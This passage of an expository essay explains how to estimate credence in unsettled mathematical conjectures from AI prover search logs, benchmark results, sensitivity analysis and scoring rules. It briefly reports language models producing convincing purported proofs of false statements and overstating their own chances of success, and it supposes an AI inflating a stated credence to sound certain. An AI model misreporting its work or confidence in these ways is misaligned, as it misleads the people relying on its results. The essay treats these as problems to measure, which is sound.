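For a series of claims, though, logical induction does constrain how failed attempts should affect credences. In Horvitz and Klein's logic problems, the conclusion followed in 68% of the cases that survived a partial search for a counterexample. If an unending series of ever larger problems had the same survival statistics, and the answers arrived soon enough to learn from, the average price of the survivors would have to approach 68 cents. If it stayed at 60 cents, a trader could run the partial search,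 buy a share in every survivor and gain an average of 8 cents a share. Bayes' rule also gives 68%, using the measured values of the prior and b. Logical induction thus supports measuring a and b over a class of similar claims, although it cannot supply their values for a new class.

An AI can also borrow the idea of traders without running the full algorithm. It could check its credences with a few fast programs: one that looks for a claim with a higher credence than something it implies, one that adds up the credences of incompatible claims, and one that compares old credences with outcomes. The first would have caught the mistake about twin primes. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the full algorithm can also be sped up by restricting the traders to faster programs, though it then misses more patterns.

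Ten years after the theory appeared, it is still used mainly as a definition. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, applies it to programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. If the length of the proof is limited, FairBot treats an opponent whose cooperation is very likely but hard to prove the same as one that is certain to defect. A logical inductor would instead assign a probability to the statement that the opponent cooperates, and revise it as more theorems were proved. Levine calls this a mathematically precise way for a limited agent to update its confidence, but gives no probability for any actual opponent.

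## Putting a number on a conjecture with an AI prover

An AI prover can measure a and b, which mathematicians usually have to guess. It can log every attempt and how much compute it used, then run the same search on problems with known answers.

### Searching in both directions

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024. The system combines a language model with the AlphaZero reinforcement learning algorithm and writes its proofs in Lean. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the system. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. AlphaProof regularly searches for proofs and disproofs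 of the statements in the library.

*DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) describes a system that searched for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time. Its developers had used a model to translate a large number of problems into Lean, and many of the translations were false. A prover that tries only to prove the statement wastes its whole search budget when the statement is false. The developers also trained the system further on the proofs found by both searches.

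By 2026 general-purpose language models could do this with simple tools. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested several of them on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, accepting a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. The model edits a Lean file, receives the compiler's errors after each edit, and submits the file to a separate checker. If the checker rejects it, a language model summarises the progress and the failed ideas, and the run continues from that summary until the money runs out. One successful run went through 1,123 summaries.

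| System | Open conjectures tried | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, up to $50 each | 492 | 147 (30%) |
| GPT-5.5, up to $50 each | 492 | 26% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, DeepMind's 2026 system, at similar cost | the same 492 | 44 (9%) |
| Claude Fable 5, up to $200 each | 100 of the 492 | 44 (44%) |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 236 from *Formal Conjectures* | 8 (3%) |

The success rate varies more than tenfold with the system and the kind of conjecture. Most of the integer-sequence conjectures had probably received little attention, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. An AI therefore has to measure a and b for its own search, on conjectures like the one it is studying, instead of taking them from a published success rate.

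### Measuring a and b from a log

The AI collects conjectures settled after its training cutoff and sorts them into true and false. It then attempts each one without web access, using the same tools, instructions and budget as on the open conjecture. The share of true conjectures it proves estimates a, and the share of false ones it disproves estimates b.

Suppose the prover proves 12 of 40 true conjectures (a = 0.30) and disproves 9 of 20 false ones (b = 0.45). If the same search neither proves nor disproves the open conjecture, the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.55 = 1.27, and a credence of 0.5 rises to 0.56. But with only 60 test problems, a could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.45 and b from 0.26 to 0.66. The credence could then be as low as 0.43 or as high as 0.71, so the test may not even establish whether the failure should raise or lower it.

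The cutoff date matters because a model that has read the answer can repeat it. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes a model that had not read the answer. A couple of days after Alpöge announced his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude replied that the conjecture was still open and asked for a source. A model in that state is ideal for a rerun, provided it has no web access. Its answer is unhelpful to a user who wants to know the conjecture's status, though, and an AI should check the recent literature before it starts work on any problem.

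Settled conjectures also tend to be easier than open ones, so the measured values of a and b will usually be too high. A better test starts before anyone knows the answers. *Formal Conjectures* ran three systems with modest budgets on a fixed set of 100 open problems, and none of them solved any. Seventeen of the problems have since been reclassified as solved, although three turned out to have older solutions in the literature. The three systems had therefore failed on all 14 newly solved problems. Even so, a system with a 19% success rate would fail on 14 independent problems about one time in twenty.

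In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed in early August that almost all the most famous problems solved by language models had been solved with examples or counterexamples. He suspected that models do best when a problem can be solved by trying many fairly standard ideas until one works. This might be a reason to set b above a, but proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP followed within four months, and Gowers had expected his account to become outdated quickly.

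He also points out that a good way to find a counterexample is to try to prove the conjecture, because the attempt may reveal a key lemma that is easier to refute. An AI therefore can't divide a run's effort neatly between proving and disproving, but it doesn't need to if it measures a and b by results.

### When runs fail together

Moalla and colleagues made sixteen runs on Erdős problem 125, and all of them ended with Lean running out of time. If each run had had an independent 0.2 chance of success, the probability of all sixteen failing would have been only 0.03. The full AlphaProof Nexus system solved the problem using the same language model but a different search.

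Different models' failures can also be correlated. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures in Adamczewski's full set. If its successes were independent of Claude Fable 5's, it should have settled about 13 of the 44 that Fable settled, but it settled 35. Much of this overlap must come from some conjectures being easier than others. Whatever the cause, once one model has failed, a second model's failure is more likely and so provides less evidence.

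The AI should therefore measure a and b over its whole series of runs, not calculate them from a single run. If a model can refute only half of all false conjectures, and each run on one of those has a 0.6 chance of success, its average refutation rate per run is 0.3. Treating ten runs as independent would then give b = 0.97, but the correct value is 0.50.

The log must also include the prompts. On six Erdős problems, one run with detailed prompts did better than six runs with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts told the model, among other things, not to give up because a problem was open. A failure under the short prompts would have been much weaker evidence than a failure under the detailed ones.

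### What a model's own confidence is worth

Asking a model how likely it is to succeed takes much less compute than rerunning it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested such forecasts in geometric analysis. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate the chance for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine.

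| Stated chance of settling the conjecture | Conjectures | Share settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0% |

The average squared error of the forecasts was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. The order of the forecasts was more useful. Given one conjecture that the model settled and one that it did not, the settled one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time.

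This overconfidence matters for credences because the chance of settling a conjecture with credence c is ca + (1 − c)b, so a model that overestimates this chance must be overestimating a, b or both. Suppose an AI starts with a credence of 0.5, believes that a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, and then fails to prove or disprove the conjecture. It will raise its credence to 0.71. If a and b are really a sixth as large, roughly the ratio Khaitan and colleagues found between actual and predicted success, the credence should rise only to 0.51.

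A forecast of success is also different from a guess about whether the conjecture is true. To measure how good such guesses are, researchers could ask a model for its credence in each of the integer-sequence conjectures before any search begins, then score the answers as provers settle the conjectures.

Models that write in ordinary mathematical prose can also produce purported proofs of false statements. *BrokenMath* (2025) tests for this with theorems from advanced competitions. A language model changes each theorem into a plausible but false statement, an expert checks it, and the tested model has to prove it. In the worst responses, the model attempts a proof. In the best, it disproves the statement and reconstructs the original theorem.

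A model's claim to have proved a conjecture is weak evidence if the model often claims to prove false statements. If it produces a convincing argument for 90% of true statements and 40% of false ones, its claim multiplies the odds that the conjecture is true by only 2.25. A proof that Lean accepts is much stronger evidence, but the formal statement it proves may not match the conjecture.

### The procedure in order

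1. Fix the exact statement, and keep a separate credence in what its author meant.
2. Choose a base rate for conjectures that were comparable when they were new.
3. Multiply the odds by likelihood ratios for checked cases and for heuristic arguments, including proofs of related claims.
4. Multiply by (1 − a)/(1 − b) for the failed attempts.
5. Add expert opinion only for what it contains beyond the earlier steps.
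6. Vary each input over its plausible values and report a range.

The Lean statement needs checking first, because a prover will settle whatever statement it receives, whether or not it matches the conjecture. Because a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture lacked a hypothesis, Moalla and colleagues' system found a short disproof of it, two decades after Grigori Perelman had proved the conjecture. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 faults in formal statements. Some came from the translation into Lean, some from conventions that the original author had left unstated, and some from mistakes in the original text. When the maintainers audited 100 statements from their collection of solved problems, at least 14 did not match the intended claim. Anyone who obtains a quick disproof of a well-studied conjecture should first suspect an error in the translation.

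The later steps overlap, so the AI must avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that checking small cases had a 0.4 chance of exposing a false conjecture, and that all attempts at refutation, including those checks, had a 0.6 chance. If none of them finds a counterexample, the correct likelihood ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5. An AI that multiplied 1/0.6 for the checked cases by 1/0.4 for the failed attempts would get about 4.2. In the fourth step, b should be the chance that the other attempts would have exposed a false conjecture that the checks had missed. Here b is 0.2/0.6, or one third, which gives a ratio of 1.5 for the other attempts, and 1/0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5.

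The same care applies to the base rate, because a rate taken from famous conjectures already reflects years of failed attempts. It applies most to expert opinion, which may depend on every other item on the list.

### The Jacobian conjecture on 18 July 2026

The day before Alpöge announced his counterexample, an AI could have worked as follows, although most of its numbers would have been judgements.

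The conjecture covers every dimension from two upwards, so it is false if it fails in any of them. Jenne and colleagues give a base rate for new conjectures, but their paper mentions the Navier–Stokes result of September, so nobody could have used that rate in July. With no better estimate available, the AI would have had to start at 0.5, with a range from 0.3 to 0.7.

The proved cases (degree two, and degrees up to 100 in two dimensions) included almost nothing of degree above two in three or more dimensions. If a false conjecture had a 0.1 chance of failing in the proved cases, those proofs multiply the odds that the conjecture is true by 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

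Counting equations gives no evidence about whether counterexamples exist, because the equations are far from independent. A map of degree three in three dimensions has 60 coefficients, and requiring a constant determinant imposes 83 equations on them. Yet infinitely many maps satisfy these equations, including the invertible map that sends (x, y, z) to (x + y³, y, z). Pinchuk's 1994 refutation of a similar claim about real numbers is weak evidence against the conjecture, and a likelihood ratio of 0.8 seems reasonable for it.

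Proof attempts had gone on since 1939, so a might be 0.3. A low b is reasonable because the number of possible polynomials is enormous and the unit distance refutation in May had revealed a neglect of counterexamples. If b is 0.2, the ratio is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

Expert opinion does not change the odds here, because the reply Cook received described mathematicians as divided. The model that wrote the reply did not know the outcome. The odds are 1 × 1.11 × 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.78, which gives a credence of 0.44.

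### The Riemann hypothesis on 19 November 2026

For the Riemann hypothesis just before its proof, the AI can also start at 0.5, with the same range. Computers had found more than 12 trillion zeros on the critical line and none off it. Here b is the chance that the first exception would have appeared by then if the hypothesis were false. By Zagier's reasoning b is close to 1, and by Odlyzko's it is close to 0. Taking the midpoint, 0.5, doubles the odds that the hypothesis is true.

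The strongest support for the hypothesis came from the theorems of Weil and others about related zeta functions, and the random model of the primes also supported it. If there was a 0.1 chance that all this evidence would look so favourable even if the hypothesis were false, the odds rise tenfold. One ratio covers both kinds of support because nobody knows how independent they are.

People had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so a might again be 0.3. For this step, b must leave out the checked zeros and cover only indirect refutations, like the one that disproved the Mertens conjecture, and 0.1 seems enough. The ratio is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78.

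Cook wrote in July that most people believed the hypothesis. That belief rested mainly on evidence already counted, so it gets a ratio of 1. The final odds are 1 × 2 × 10 × 0.78, or about 15.6, and the credence is 0.94.

### Which inputs drive the results

In the table below, the figures in brackets are the plausible range for each ratio. Each credence column shows what happens when that input alone moves across its range. The last row combines the uncertainties, on the assumption that the errors are independent and partly cancel. (It adds the squares of the shifts in the logarithm of the odds and takes the square root.)

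| Input | Jacobian: ratio | Jacobian: credence | Riemann: ratio | Riemann: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 (0.43–2.33) | 0.25–0.64 | 1 (0.43–2.33) | 0.87–0.97 |
| Checked cases | 1.11 (1.05–1.25) | 0.42–0.47 | 2 (1.11–10) | 0.90–0.99 |
| Heuristic arguments and related results | 0.8 (0.6–1) | 0.37–0.49 | 10 (3–30) | 0.82–0.98 |
| Failed attempts | 0.88 (0.42–1.8) | 0.27–0.62 | 0.78 (0.3–1.29) | 0.86–0.96 |
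| Expert opinion beyond the rest | 1 (0.8–1.25) | 0.38–0.49 | 1 (0.8–1.25) | 0.93–0.95 |
| All together | 0.78 | 0.44 (0.19–0.71) | 15.6 | 0.94 (0.71–0.99) |

For the Jacobian conjecture, the starting odds and the failed attempts matter most, and the AI had little information about either. A log of two-sided searches on similar conjectures would have reduced the uncertainty about the failed attempts. For the Riemann hypothesis, the credence stays above 0.8 whichever single input changes. It depends mostly on how much weight the related theorems deserve and less on the failed attempts.

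Anyone who picks these ratios after the event will be tempted to choose ones that give the right answer. One safeguard is to calculate what inputs a confident answer would have required. With the other inputs unchanged, a credence of 0.1 in the Jacobian conjecture would have required a ratio of 0.125 for failed attempts. That means at least an 88% chance, the figure when b is zero, that someone would already have proved the conjecture if it were true. Such a high chance would have been hard to defend on 18 July. A credence of 0.44 did not predict what happened the next day, but the evidence available at the time gave no good reason to predict it.

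A second safeguard is to have a model whose training data ends before the outcome choose the ratios from a dated file of evidence. The version of Claude that Cook questioned could have done this for the Jacobian conjecture. It also helps to check that someone had stressed a piece of evidence before it was vindicated. Edwards stressed the theorems about related zeta functions before Alpöge's proof made them look more important, so including them is not hindsight, although the factor of ten may still reflect it.

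### When to keep searching

Under Horvitz and Klein's rule, the AI should keep searching only while the expected improvement in a decision is greater than the loss from the delay, so a search has no value unless its result could change what someone does.

Suppose a company could use a method that earns $1 million if a conjecture is true and loses $3 million if it is false. The company should use the method only if its credence in the conjecture is above 0.75. Its credence is now 0.68, so it doesn't use the method and earns nothing.

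A further search would find a counterexample with probability 0.6 if one exists. The chance that it finds one is therefore 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19, in which case the company still earns nothing. If the search finds none, the credence rises to 0.84 and the company goes ahead. The probability that the conjecture is false and the search misses the counterexample is 0.32 × 0.4 = 0.128, so the company's expected earnings before the cost of the search are 0.68 × $1 million − 0.128 × $3 million = $296,000. The company should pay for the search if it costs less than that.

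A weaker search, with a 0.2 chance of finding a counterexample if there is one, is worth nothing by itself. If it finds none, the credence rises only to 0.73 and the company still holds back. But two independent searches like this are together worth about $66,000, because the credence rises to 0.77 if both find none. An AI that considers only the next step may stop too early, as Horvitz and Klein warn, so it should also estimate the value of longer searches.

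Each further success tends to cost more. In Adamczewski's experiment, the share of conjectures settled rose by about ten percentage points each time the spending limit went up tenfold. At that rate, raising the limit from $50 to $500 would cost at most $450 more per conjecture and add about 0.1 to the chance of settling it, which comes to at most $4,500 per additional success. Raising it again to $5,000 would cost at most $45,000 per additional success.

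How the AI spends the money also matters. On five Erdős problems, Moalla and colleagues found that a single long run solved 82.5% at an average cost of $138, counting failures, while three shorter runs needed $202 to do at least as well. Repeated runs reached higher success rates at larger budgets. Even poorly calibrated forecasts can help the AI choose among many conjectures. In the geometric analysis study, the model settled 24% of the 17 conjectures it had given a chance of at least 0.75, and 7% of the others.

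### Scoring the credences later

An AI should record each credence with its date and inputs so that someone can score it once the answer is known. Expected squared error is lowest when an AI reports the credence it actually holds. If it believes a claim with credence 0.7 and reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.21. If it reports 0.9 to sound more certain, its expected score rises to 0.25, which is worse. The *logarithmic score*, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, also favors honest reports but penalizes misplaced certainty more. The penalty for giving a false claim a credence of 1 is infinite.

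| Credence | Outcome | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture, 0.44 | False | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Riemann hypothesis, 0.94 | True | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Always 0.5 | Either | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both credences were closer to the truth than 0.5 would have been, but two cases can't validate the procedure, especially when the person who chose the inputs knew the answers. Checking calibration takes many more cases. Even if an AI is perfectly calibrated and gives 25 independent claims a credence of 0.8 each, anywhere from 16 to 24 of them could easily turn out to be true.

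Scoring only the settled conjectures can make a calibrated AI look bad, because false conjectures may be refuted sooner than true ones are proved. Suppose it gives each of 100 conjectures a credence of 0.8, and 80 of them are true. If mathematicians and machines prove 10% of the true ones and refute 50% of the false ones within five years, only eight of the 18 settled conjectures will be true.

To avoid this, the AI can state three probabilities for a fixed date: that someone will have proved the conjecture, that someone will have refuted it, and that it will still be open. In the example, these are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and 0.82. On that date, all 100 conjectures can be scored, and the scores test the AI's estimates of a and b for future work as well as its credence.
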